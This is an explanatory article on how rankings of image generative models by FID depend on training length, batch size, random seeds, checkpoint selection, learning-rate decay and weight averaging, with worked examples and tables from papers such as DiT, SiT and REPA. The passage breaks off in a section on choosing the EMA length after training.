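# Reproducibility of generative-model comparisons: training length, learning-rate decay and random seeds

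## What is compared when two generative models are ranked

A generative model is a neural network trained on many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as images, text or sound. Researchers who propose a new model usually support it with a table that gives one score per model. For image models the score is nearly always the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) observe in *The FID Lottery* that most papers report a single FID from a single trained network. A difference of half a point can change the ranking.

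A table that ranks generative models lists them by name, but each score depends on a whole recipe: the data, architecture, optimizer, training length, any weight averaging and the random seed. Two teams can train the same model with different recipes and get scores that differ more than those of two rival models.

### How image generators learn

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the idea in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes any image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. Training changes D to raise the quantity

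V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

and changes G to lower it. The updates alternate, and in the original experiments each update of D came before one update of G. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory the contest ends when the fakes match the data so well that D outputs ½ for every image. In practice the two networks have to stay in step, because a generator that gets too many updates against an unchanging discriminator may collapse and turn many different z into the same picture. V is also a poor guide to image quality, since a value near the ideal can mean good images or merely a weak discriminator. Hence the need for an outside score.

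A diffusion model uses one network and a simpler task. Each training example starts as a real image x₀. The program draws random noise ε and a noise level t, and mixes image and noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows, so a high t leaves almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture and t and predicts ε, and the training loss is the squared error of its prediction. Generating a new image starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. Flow matching is closely related but uses a straight-line mixture, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε. The network predicts the velocity ε − x₀, which is the direction in which the mixture moves as t rises, and generation follows that velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. Ma, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *SiT*, took an existing diffusion model, kept its architecture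 and training settings, and switched it to flow matching.

### One run, from first weights to published score

That existing model was the Diffusion Transformer, or DiT, which Peebles and Xie (2022) presented in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. They described their recipe in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The training data are ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, in 1,000 labelled classes, at 256 × 256 pixels. The largest network, DiT-XL/2, has 675 million weights, most of which start at random values.

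The program then takes a batch of 256 images, flips some of them horizontally, compresses them with a separate, fixed network, adds noise, and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. One such update is a training step. The learning rate sets the size of the change, here 0.0001. A schedule sets the learning rate at every step, and Peebles and Xie used the simplest one, a constant rate. Many other recipes lower the rate during training, which is called learning-rate decay. Some follow a smooth formula, and others cut the rate at steps chosen in advance, known as scheduler milestones.

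An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 1.28 million images and batches of 256, an epoch takes 5,000 steps, so 400,000 steps make 80 epochs. With batches of 1,024, the same 400,000 steps would make 320 epochs. Models from two papers that both report "400K steps" may therefore have processed very different amounts of data. Each example appears about (steps × batch size ÷ number of examples) times. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) uses this formula to count exposures in a million-step run on small diffusion transformers.

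The program also keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. After each step, the new average equals 0.9999 times the old average plus 0.0001 times the current weights. The average therefore reaches back roughly 10,000 steps, or two epochs in this run. Peebles and Xie scored only the averaged weights, so their published score is not for the weights from any single training step.

The training seed starts the random-number generator that determines the initial weights, the order of the images, and the noise added at each training step. The same recipe with a different training seed therefore gives a different finished network. The sampling seed determines the noise from which the finished model generates its images. For DiT, this is done for 50,000 images, with 250 noise-removing steps for each.

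One more choice comes after training. During training the program occasionally blanks out the class label, so that the network can predict noise with a label ("golden retriever") and without one. Classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = unlabelled prediction + s × (labelled prediction − unlabelled prediction)

With s = 1 this is the labelled prediction. A larger s pushes the image further towards its class. The results that Ma and colleagues collected for DiT and their own model, SiT, show that guidance has a very large effect on FID, even though it needs no retraining.

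| Training length | Guidance strength | DiT-XL | SiT-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 steps (80 epochs) | none | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| 7 million steps (1,400 epochs) | none | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| 7 million steps (1,400 epochs) | 1.5 | 2.27 | 2.06 |

SiT scores better than DiT in every row, and the comparison is careful, with the same architecture, the same training settings and no extra tuning. But the gaps between rows are far larger than the gaps between columns, so comparing DiT's 9.6 from the long run with SiT's 17.2 from the short one reverses the ranking, even though both numbers are correct.

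Models are usually trained only once, largely because of the compute required. Peebles and Xie trained DiT-XL/2 at about 5.7 steps a second on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At that speed, 400,000 steps take about 19 hours and 7 million take two weeks. Few groups want to repeat that several times to learn how much of a score was due to chance. The DiT training recipe has also become a standard baseline, and *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) adopts its default settings to compare fairly with the original.

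### The score: Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It compares two sets of images, one real and one generated. Each image goes through Inception-v3, a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs, and the last pooling layer turns it into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. The score then compares the averages and spreads of those features:

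FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C·Cᵣ)^½)

In this formula, m is the mean feature list of the generated images and mᵣ that of the real ones. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between the two, which the formula squares. C and Cᵣ are the covariance matrices of the two sets, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The power ½ is a matrix square root, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula approximates both sets of features as Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Heusel and colleagues took the real statistics from the whole training set and the generated ones from 50,000 images. That number became the convention and gives the score its other common name, FID-50K.

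With a single feature, the covariances become ordinary variances, and FID becomes (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)². Suppose the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on that feature.

- A model whose images have mean 11 and standard deviation 2 scores 1² + 0² = 1. Its images vary as much as the real ones but are off target.
- A model with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 scores 0² + 1² = 1. It is on target but too uniform.
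- A model with mean 11 and standard deviation 1 scores 1² + 1² = 2.

Two models with quite different faults can have the same FID. The score describes a whole set of images, not a single image. It also cannot detect copying. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) points out that a model that stored its training images would score perfectly. The result can also shift with details the formula leaves open, such as how the images are resized and which software computes the features.

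FID works only for images, so Heusel and colleagues evaluated their text experiments with a measure based on how often short runs of characters occur. Most of the evidence on unstable rankings concerns image models and FID, and its exact numbers may not apply to text or sound.

### Three ways to reproduce a result

Suppose a paper reports that model B beats model A. Another team might rerun the original code on the original data and check that it gets the same numbers. It might instead reimplement the method from the written description and check that the score is close. Or it might use different seeds, longer training or another data set and check whether B still wins.

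Researchers don't agree on what to call these activities. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found that the same few terms covered eight different concerns. They call a rerun by another team reproducibility, and use replicability for getting the same or congruent results with different code, data or both. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, also count rebuilding as a kind of reproducibility, and keep replicability for deliberate changes to the experiment. Some fields have used the two words the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions to match wider scientific usage, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and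 Software/Data Management* (2023). The verbs rerun, rebuild and confirm avoid this ambiguity.

For a ranking, confirmation matters most. A rerun with the original seed should return nearly the same FID, and so the same order, even if that order was due to chance. A rebuild mostly tests how well the paper describes the method. If the paper leaves out the decay schedule, the second team will have to guess it and may fail to match the score for that reason alone. Desai and colleagues argue that when checks disagree, the more demanding kind should generally take precedence. That seems right here, but if B loses to A on a new data set, the original claim may still hold for the old one, though it is narrower than it sounded.

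### A ranking that reverses

The next table gives invented figures for two imaginary models, A and B, whose recipes stay fixed except for training length and seed.

| Invented FID scores | 80 epochs, seed 1 | 200 epochs, seed 1 | 200 epochs, seed 2 | 400 epochs, seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Model B | 20.0 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |

A team that trains models A and B for 80 epochs will find A ahead by two points, while a team that trains them for 400 will find B ahead by a point and a half. At 200 epochs, the winner depends on the seed. Neither team has cheated, and anyone who reruns either team's code will get the same winner that team did. The comparison is worse if the inventor of A trains it for 200 epochs but copies B's score of 20.0 from an older paper that stopped at 80. The inventor would then report a lead of 7.7 points, nearly all of it due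 to the difference in training length.

Both kinds of reversal are plausible. Dufour and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 1.3% of the mean FID between retrained copies of one SiT model, so seed effects of this size are ordinary. On training length, Heusel and colleagues compared standard GAN training with their own method, which gives the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates. The standard method improved faster at first, but theirs ended with the better FID. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the best scores were 21.4 for standard training after 70,000 updates and 12.5 for the new method after 225,000. They chose those stopping points by watching when FID stopped falling, a practice called checkpoint selection. If they had stopped both methods at the same early point, the ranking could have been reversed.

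### The steps of a fair comparison

Lucic and colleagues concluded that there is no single right way to compare two models, and listed what a comparison has to settle besides the metric: architecture, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training), random seed, data set and computing budget. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, would have authors ask whether a claimed gain is larger than the variation between runs. Put in order, the work looks roughly like this:

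1. Train both models for the same length, in a unit that means the same thing for both, or show the scores at several lengths.
2. Set the learning-rate schedule by the same rule for each model, and report when and how the rate falls.
3. Repeat the training with several seeds and report the spread.
4. Give each model the same tuning budget, meaning the number of settings and runs a team tries before it reports a result.
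5. Score every model with the same software, the same real images, the same number of generated images and the same treatment of guidance.
6. Check whether the gap between the models is larger than the variation that seeds alone produce, and call the result a tie if it is not.
7. Publish the full recipe, and have someone else run it.

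## Matching the length of training

Papers on image generators give training length in steps, in epochs or sometimes in hours of computing. Converting steps to epochs requires the batch size. On ImageNet, 400,000 steps are 80 epochs at DiT's batch size of 256 but only 40 at a batch size of 128.

Published scores provide a check on the conversion between steps and epochs. *Representation Entanglement for Generation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an FID of 33.0 for SiT-B/2, a small version of SiT, after 400,000 steps. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 33.02 for the same model after 80 epochs. These are almost certainly the same result, with the training length given in different units.

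Two models trained for the same number of epochs receive different numbers of weight updates if their batch sizes differ. A 200-epoch run that makes 1 million updates at batch size 256 makes only 250,000 at batch size 1,024. Neither epochs nor updates are clearly the right measure of training length in this case, so the simplest course is to use the same batch size for both models.

### One table, several rankings

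Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, did this, keeping the batch size at 256 to match DiT and SiT. They introduced REPA, which adds a term to the training loss. The term rewards the generator when its internal features resemble those of a frozen image-recognition network. Wu and colleagues went further with a method called REG, in which the generator also learns to produce a one-token summary of the image taken from the recognition network. They list unguided FID scores for the same large model, SiT-XL/2, trained in all three ways at batch size 256:

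| Training steps (epochs) | SiT-XL/2 | SiT-XL/2 + REPA | SiT-XL/2 + REG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (40) | – | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| 400,000 (80) | 17.2 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 1 million (200) | – | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 million (800) | – | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 7 million (1,400) | 8.3 | – | – |

At 400,000 steps (80 epochs), REPA beats plain SiT by 9.3 points. Comparing REPA at 200,000 steps with SiT at 7 million puts SiT ahead by 2.8 points. When the longest run of each is compared, REPA leads by 2.4 points, although SiT trained for nearly twice as long. REPA does look like the better method, since it also beats SiT's 400,000-step score with half the training. But most of its lead at 400,000 steps comes from learning faster, and a paper that reports only that comparison makes the lead look about four times as large as it is at the end of training.

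Readers can easily take a result from the wrong row because Wu and colleagues list the same 675 million weights for SiT-XL/2 with and without REPA. They make a similar mistake in their introduction, where they write that SiT-L/2, a medium-sized model, beat the 4-million-step REPA model after 400,000 steps of training with REPA. The table gives that combination 9.7, well behind the 4-million-step model's 5.9. The model that did beat it, at 4.6, used REG, as the abstract correctly states.

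Authors often turn such tables into a speed-up. Yu and colleagues describe REPA as more than 17.5 times faster (7 million steps divided by 400,000). Wu and colleagues report that REG matches REPA's 4-million-step score in 170,000 steps, 23 times faster. These ratios depend heavily on the target score, and choosing a target from the nearly flat end of the slower method's curve inflates them. REPA had already reached 6.4 after 1 million steps and improved by only half a point over the next 3 million. REG passes 8.3 at about 110,000 steps and 5.9 at about 170,000, so with 6.4 as the target it would be roughly six to nine times faster than REPA.

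### When the curves cross

A method can also be ahead early and behind later, even when one team trains everything. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*) trained SiT-XL/2 with REPA alone and with REPA plus a second term that makes the model copy the recognition network's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image bears on the others. After 40 epochs the combination was ahead, with a score of 9.9 against 10.7 (lower is better). After 100 epochs REPA alone was ahead, with 7.5 against 8.1. If the variation between seeds is near the 1.3% that Dufour and colleagues measured for another SiT model, it is about 0.1 at these scores, so both gaps are probably real.

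Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the REPA term helps the model learn the broad content of images but later interferes with learning fine detail. For one layer of the network, they compared the directions in which the ordinary training loss and the REPA term push the weights. For images with little noise, the two directions agreed slightly at first, were almost unrelated between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, and were opposed after that. When they switched off both extra terms at epoch 50, the score at epoch 100 was 5.3, better than either version that kept them.

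Their evidence on exactly when to drop the terms is weaker. In their table, the model that dropped them at 250,000 steps has a worse score at 400,000 steps (7.3) than the model that kept them (5.5), but the caption of one of their plots describes the model that dropped them as better at that point.

Methods that use a pretrained network are designed to speed up early training, so they should look best in short comparisons, such as an 80-epoch test. This is a problem because many groups can afford only short comparisons.

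### Rankings assembled from many papers

Most tables combine a team's own runs with scores copied from other papers, whose models were trained for different numbers of epochs. *Semantic Detour Flow* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares its model, Detour, with systems trained for between 160 and 1,400 epochs on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Detour has an FID of 1.43 after 200 epochs and 1.35 after 320. SiD2, trained for 1,280 epochs, scores 1.38, which is better than the shorter Detour run but worse than the longer one. PixelGen scores 1.83 after 160 epochs, about the same as the much larger JiT-G after 600 epochs (1.82) but well ahead of JiT-G after 200 (2.15).

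Dao and colleagues handle training length better than most. They print the epochs beside each score and put the models trained for 200 epochs or fewer in a separate block, where Detour leads. That block still mixes 160 epochs with 200, and networks of 465 million weights with one of 2 billion. Their strongest evidence is a smaller experiment in which they trained the same 296-million-weight network for 80 epochs with ordinary pixel-space training and with the full Detour recipe. Without guidance, the scores were 48.3 and 15.8, and neither training length nor network size can explain that gap.

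### Equal epochs, equal compute or a plateau

Researchers usually train both models for the same number of epochs at the same batch size, so both are trained on the same examples the same number of times. This is also the easiest method to check, because anyone can find the epoch count in the paper. It works best when the two models need about the same compute per step, as SiT and DiT do.

A comparison at unequal training lengths can still be informative. *Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares a SiT-XL/2 baseline, retrained from scratch under the paper's own recipe, at 1.75 million steps with a modified model at 600,000. The modified model had the better unguided FID, 6.92. Because it won with about a third of the training, the ranking is fairly safe as long as extra training helps the baseline. The comparison doesn't show how large the lead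 would be at equal length.

Methods trained for the same number of epochs can use different amounts of compute, because some do more work per step. *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (2026) reports that RARE, a relative of REPA, takes 0.188 seconds per step, against 0.218 for a rival called iREPA. To reach 400,000 steps, RARE needed 167 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), which is 14% less than iREPA and 11% less than HASTE, the method of Wang and colleagues. But RARE also needs a preliminary model to choose which layer of the recognition network to copy, and training one takes 19 GPU-hours if the team doesn't already have it. Including that brings RARE to about 186 GPU-hours, nearly the same as the roughly 188 for HASTE.

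Equal compute can change the ranking as well as the bill. Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseRater*, trained a small network, the rater, to judge which random noise is most useful for a given training image. At each step the program draws several candidate noises per image, scores them all and trains on the best one. More candidates mean more scoring work. Starting from a DiT-S/2 model that had already trained for 400,000 steps, they continued with different numbers of candidates and compared the unguided FID in two ways:

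| Candidate noises per image | After 80,000 more steps | After 17.6 more GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rater) | 61.69 | 61.69 |
| 2 | 60.38 | 60.98 |
| 4 | 59.97 | 60.62 |
| 8 | 60.97 | 61.74 |

With eight candidates, the model beats ordinary training by 0.72 at equal steps but does slightly worse at equal compute. The most detailed rater is best at equal steps, but a coarser one that needs less compute is best per GPU-hour, 60.43 to 60.62. The compute column still understates what the method uses, since it leaves out about 16 GPU-hours for training the rater, nearly as much as the whole continuation run. Zhao and colleagues spread those hours over future runs and put the comparison that includes them in an appendix. This seems reasonable for a lab that will reuse the rater many times, but not for someone who trains one model.

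GPU-hours depend on the chip, the software and how carefully someone optimized the code, so a new method can look slow only because its code is rough. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this but misses the time a program spends moving data. Papers also normally leave the earlier training of a frozen recognition network out of the total, though Dao and colleagues at least mark the models that rely on one.

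The remaining option is to train each model until its score stops improving. This suits a claim about the best quality a method can reach, and it matters to people who will use a finished model without training it themselves. The largest model in *PixelDiT* (2025), for example, scored 2.36 after 80 epochs, 1.61 after 320 and 1.54 after 800. The first 240 extra epochs improved the score by 0.75, and the next 480 improved it by only 0.07. Stopping at 320 would have saved 60% of the training and would probably not have changed the model's rank against a rival scoring 1.8, but it would have put the model behind a rival scoring 1.58.

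Deciding whether a training curve is flat takes judgement. In *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), one model's best FID went from 1.0462 at 180 epochs to 1.0476 at 222, and another model's FID got slightly worse, from 1.288 at 300 epochs to 1.316 at 390. The researchers attribute this to diminishing returns and add that they would need repeated evaluations to judge significance. In the same runs, the Inception Score, an older measure of image quality, generally kept rising at a fixed guidance strength. Similarly, Dao and colleagues found that Detour's FID with ordinary classifier-free guidance stopped improving after epoch 160, while its unguided FID kept improving. A plateau therefore applies only to a particular recipe and score, since another score may still be improving and a cut in the learning rate can restart progress.

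Showing the whole training curve for both models avoids having to pick one length. *SWIFT* (2026) trained its method and a baseline for 240 epochs on matched hardware and scored both at 36 matched points from epoch 20 onward. SWIFT had the lower FID at every point, and the gap was still 0.26 at the end, which rules out a crossing between epochs 20 and 240. The 36 comparisons are weaker evidence than 36 independent ones would be, because they all come from one pair of runs and neighbouring points tend to have similar scores.

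More often, a team draws a curve only for its own model. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) plots the new model's FID throughout training but marks each baseline as a single point at its final reported score. This makes the older models look slow, because the plot doesn't show how early they approached that score. On such a plot, PixelDiT would appear only at 800 epochs with an FID of 1.54, although it had come within 0.07 of that score by epoch 320.

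### Which checkpoint gets the score

A training run saves its weights at intervals as checkpoints. Even when two runs have the same length, researchers have to decide which checkpoint to report. Lucic and colleagues computed FID every 5 epochs, comparing 10,000 generated images with 10,000 test images, and kept the best value from each run. They described this as simulating early stopping, which means ending a run when its score stops improving.

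Reporting the lowest FID seen during training favours models whose scores fluctuate more. Suppose two models both have a typical FID of 20 late in training, but the standard deviation between checks is 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 20 independent checks will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations below the typical value. The reported FID would then be about 19.6 for the first model and 18.1 for the second, a difference of 1.5 points due only to fluctuation. Successive checks are not independent in practice, so the real advantage is smaller, but it still favours the less stable model.

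The gain from picking the lowest score also depends on the number of checks. Lucic and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and for 20 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each run therefore had 20 chances to find a low score on CIFAR-10 and 4 on MNIST, where the expected gain falls to about one standard deviation. Within each data set every model had the same number of chances, which is what matters for a ranking. The researchers also retrained each winning setting 50 times and averaged the results. Averaging removes the luck of a single run, but each of the 50 numbers is already the lowest from its own run, so a model with erratic scores keeps its advantage.

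There is a reasonable argument for picking the best checkpoint, since GAN training can collapse late and no sensible user would keep the collapsed version. The problem is using the same measurement both to choose the checkpoint and to report its quality. A team can instead choose using one set of generated images, then generate a fresh set from the chosen checkpoint and report the FID of that. The fresh score reflects the quality of those weights rather than the luck of particular images, although the checkpoint may still be an unusually good point in an erratic run. A rule fixed in advance, such as always scoring the last checkpoint, avoids this selection problem but may land on an unusually bad point. Averaging the weights (EMA) makes that less likely.

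The same bias can affect comparisons of training length. With a check every epoch, a 1,000-epoch run has 50 times as many chances of a low score as a 20-epoch run, so some of the apparent benefit of longer training may come from the extra checks.

### Settings that suit one length may not suit another

The length of a run can also affect which settings are best. Dumont, Ju and Mueller (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization of Generative Adversarial Network Models for High-Energy Physics Simulations*, trained small GANs to imitate a physics simulator. In their first task, the GAN predicts the direction in which a particle flies off when a cluster of matter breaks up. They scored the GANs by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, so lower is better. They kept the best epoch of each run, not the last.

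The generator's learning rate affected the results more than any other setting. The experiments varied it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ at several training lengths, with everything else fixed. With 20 epochs, only rates between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ gave good results. With more epochs the good range widened, and the smallest rates did well only with many epochs. The best model from a later 1,000-epoch search used a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the range that worked at 20 epochs.

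A team that tunes in short runs and then trains the winner for a long time may discard early on the setting that would have been best for the long run. The opposite mistake is to take a baseline's published learning rate, chosen for a long run, and use it in a much shorter one. The baseline will then look worse than it should, even though both models get the same number of epochs. Dumont and colleagues worked with tiny networks on physics data and did not use FID, so their numbers will not carry over to image models. The explanation probably will, because smaller updates mean that more of them are needed to move the weights the same distance. If a comparison uses a new training length, both models need their learning rates checked at that length.

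### When the epoch count is missing

When a model's epoch count is unreported, tables in other papers usually show a dash. Wu and colleagues put a dash beside DiffiT, a competing image model, and Dao and colleagues' table for 512 × 512 images contains both a dash and an entry of "320+". Plots omit the model. For example, the efficiency comparison in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) covers only earlier methods "with reported epoch counts". Other warning signs are a step count without a batch size, a training time without the hardware, or a statement that the model was trained until convergence.

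The code is the best place to find the length of training. The configuration file normally sets the number of steps or epochs and the batch size. Many programs give the batch size per processor, so the true batch size is that number times the number of processors. If the program accumulates several batches before each update, the result must also be multiplied by the number of batches accumulated. A mistake in the batch size can put the epoch count out by a factor of eight or more. Flipped copies of images don't usually count as extra data. For a GAN, a "step" can mean an update of the generator or of the discriminator, so its definition is also worth checking.

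The configuration gives the planned number of training steps, and a log shows how many were run. If the log is missing too, a released checkpoint may still provide that number, because its file name often includes the step number and the saved state of an optimizer such as Adam normally includes a step counter. Without either source, dividing the running time by the time per step gives an estimate. For RARE, 400,000 steps at 0.188 seconds each take about 21 hours, so its 167 GPU-hours correspond to eight GPUs.

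Runs that continue from an earlier model need extra care. Zhao and colleagues label their last results "+80k", but those models had trained for 480,000 steps in all. In *PixelDiT*, the 512 × 512 model starts from the 320-epoch model for smaller images and trains for up to 530 more epochs. Dao and colleagues correctly add these and list 850 epochs, but an epoch on images with four times as many pixels generally takes far more computation, so that total isn't comparable to 850 epochs at one size.

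If none of this works, the score can stay in the table with its training length marked as unknown. Estimating the length from where the score would fall on a similar model's training curve assumes that the two models learn at the same speed, which is usually the point in dispute. The only real substitute is retraining the model for a known number of epochs, which takes a lot of compute.

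## Setting and reporting learning-rate decay

Two training runs with the same architecture and number of steps can still use different learning-rate schedules. One team may hold the rate constant for all 400,000 steps, while another lowers it over the last 40,000. Lowering the rate often improves the score, so if a team does this only for its own new model, part of that model's lead may come from the schedule.

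### Why a lower rate improves the score

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program estimates the gradient from one batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. Gradients are especially noisy for diffusion models because the program also draws random noise and a random noise level for every image.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work out the effect of this noise on a model with a single weight, x, and the loss L(x) = ½·d·x². The number d sets how sharply the loss curves, and the best value of x is 0. The true gradient is d·x, but the program gets d·x + ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean 0 and variance σ². One step with learning rate η gives

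new x = x − η(d·x + ξ) = (1 − ηd)·x − ηξ

The first term pulls x towards 0 and the second pushes it a random distance away. Even a weight that sits exactly at the best value moves off it at the next step. After many steps the pull and the pushes balance, and the variance of x, written v, stops changing. The new error is independent of x, so the two variances add:

v = (1 − ηd)²·v + η²σ²

Solving this gives v = ησ² ÷ (d(2 − ηd)), provided ηd lies between 0 and 2. The average loss is ½·d·v, and the lowest possible loss is 0, so the excess loss is

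ησ² ÷ (2(2 − ηd))

This noise floor is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01 when d = σ = 1. Training longer at the same rate does not lower it, but doubling the batch size halves σ² and therefore the floor.

Using the small rate from the start doesn't work well either, because the distance to the best value shrinks by only 1% per step at a rate of 0.01, compared with 10% at 0.1. The next table gives the expected loss after 200 steps for a weight that starts at x = 10, again with d = σ = 1.

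| Schedule | Expected loss after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.90 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from step 10 | 0.14 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from step 50 | 0.0037 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from step 100 | 0.0057 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from step 190 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.026 |

All six runs use the same model, starting point and number of steps. Cutting the learning rate at step 10 is too early, because x is still about 3.5 away from its target and then approaches it slowly. Cutting it at step 190 leaves only ten small steps, which is too few for the earlier fluctuations to die away.

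Real networks have millions of weights and irregular loss surfaces, but a similar result holds for any smooth loss f. Over T steps of ordinary gradient descent at a constant, sufficiently small rate, the average squared size of the gradient is at most

2(f(start) − f(lowest)) ÷ (ηT) + Lησ²

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second doesn't depend on T at all, so only a lower rate or a less noisy gradient can reduce it.

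None of this predicts FID, which can vary independently of the loss. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model with seven optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. The denoising losses were nearly identical, but the FIDs ranged from 6.3 to 15.3.

### Averaging the weights instead

An exponential moving average attacks the same noise without touching the learning rate. Let β be the share of the old average that the program keeps at each step, which is 0.9999 in DiT's recipe. In the one-weight model, Hu and colleagues show that averaging multiplies the variance by

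(1 − β)(1 + βb) ÷ ((1 + β)(1 − βb)), where b = 1 − ηd

With η = 0.1 and β = 0.99, this factor is 0.087, so the excess loss falls from 0.026 to 0.0023, slightly lower than the 0.0025 from cutting the learning rate tenfold. This partly explains why recipes such as DiT's can work with a constant rate.

Weight averaging and learning-rate decay aren't fully interchangeable. If the valley in the loss is steeper on one side than the other, the weight spends more time on the shallow side. The average then settles slightly away from the lowest point, and averaging for longer doesn't correct this. Lowering the learning rate does, because it keeps the weight closer to the bottom. Averaging, however, lets the underlying weights keep taking full-size steps.

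Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) found in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* that averaging a model's weights can replace the last phase of learning-rate decay. When they trained image classifiers with a learning rate that fell smoothly towards zero, the best averaged model always appeared before three quarters of the planned epochs had passed. On one data set, the averaged model peaked at epoch 150 and got worse as the rate fell further. The exact timing is unlikely to carry over to image generators, which have a different task and are scored differently.

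### The common schedules

Most published schedules follow one of a few formulas. In the table, η₀ is the highest learning rate and t is the current step.

| Schedule | Learning rate at step t | Numbers needed to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | η₀ | η₀ |
| Step decay | η₀ × kᵐ, where m counts the milestones already passed | η₀, the factor k, every milestone |
| Cosine decay | η_min + ½(η₀ − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − s)/T)) | η₀, the final rate η_min, the start s, the length T |
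| Constant, then linear decay | η₀ until step s, then η₀(1 − (t − s)/T) | η₀, s, T |
| Inverse square root | η₀ ÷ √max(t/t_ref, 1) | η₀, t_ref |

Many recipes also begin with a warm-up, a short stretch in which the rate climbs from near zero to η₀.

Cosine decay lowers the learning rate slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. Many teams stretch it over the whole run, so the learning rate at every step depends on the planned length. In a run planned for 800 epochs, the learning rate at epoch 80 is still about 98% of its highest value. A checkpoint saved then will probably score worse than the final model from a run planned for 80 epochs, because it has had almost no decay. With a constant learning rate, any checkpoint is the same as the end of a shorter run.

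The constant-then-linear schedule, called warmup-stable-decay, lets a team begin the decay at any time, so the training length need not be fixed in advance. Schaipp (2025), in *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, compared it with cosine decay on a small diffusion model of fluid flow, with three runs per setting. The two reached similar losses, but the best peak rate for warmup-stable-decay was about half that for cosine. Switching schedules without retuning the peak rate would therefore have put one of them at a disadvantage. The generated flows also looked worse with warmup-stable-decay at the rate that gave the lowest loss. An inverse-square-root schedule with a final linear decay had a higher loss than either, but its samples were more consistently good than those from warmup-stable-decay. Schaipp judged the samples by eye, so the evidence on sample quality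 is fairly weak.

With inverse-square-root decay, the learning rate stays at η₀ until step t_ref, then falls to η₀/2 at step 4t_ref and η₀/4 at step 16t_ref.

Schedule-free optimization keeps the learning rate constant and gets its stability from averaging. It tracks three versions of the weights:

y = (1 − β)·z + β·x

new z = z − γ × (gradient at y)

new x = x + (new z − x) ÷ (t + 1)

The z weights take steps at the full learning rate γ throughout training. The x weights, which the program uses to generate images, are the plain average of every z so far. The gradient is computed at y, a point between x and z. The average covers the whole run, whereas an ordinary EMA covers a fixed number of recent steps. In the one-weight model, the variance of x falls in proportion to 1/t without lowering the learning rate. In practice, teams combine this method with AdamW, the standard optimizer for diffusion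 transformers, and give less weight to the warm-up steps.

### Choosing the EMA length after training

The length of the weight average and the learning-rate schedule affect each other, so tuning one can easily spoil the other. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest measurements of this. They were made on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels with a U-Net, the convolutional design that most image diffusion models used before transformers replaced it.

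Their method makes it possible to pick the EMA length once training is over. They first replaced the exponential average with one that weights step τ in proportion to τ^γ:

average at step t = (γ + 1) ÷ t^(γ+1) × ∫₀ᵗ τ^γ θ(τ) dτ

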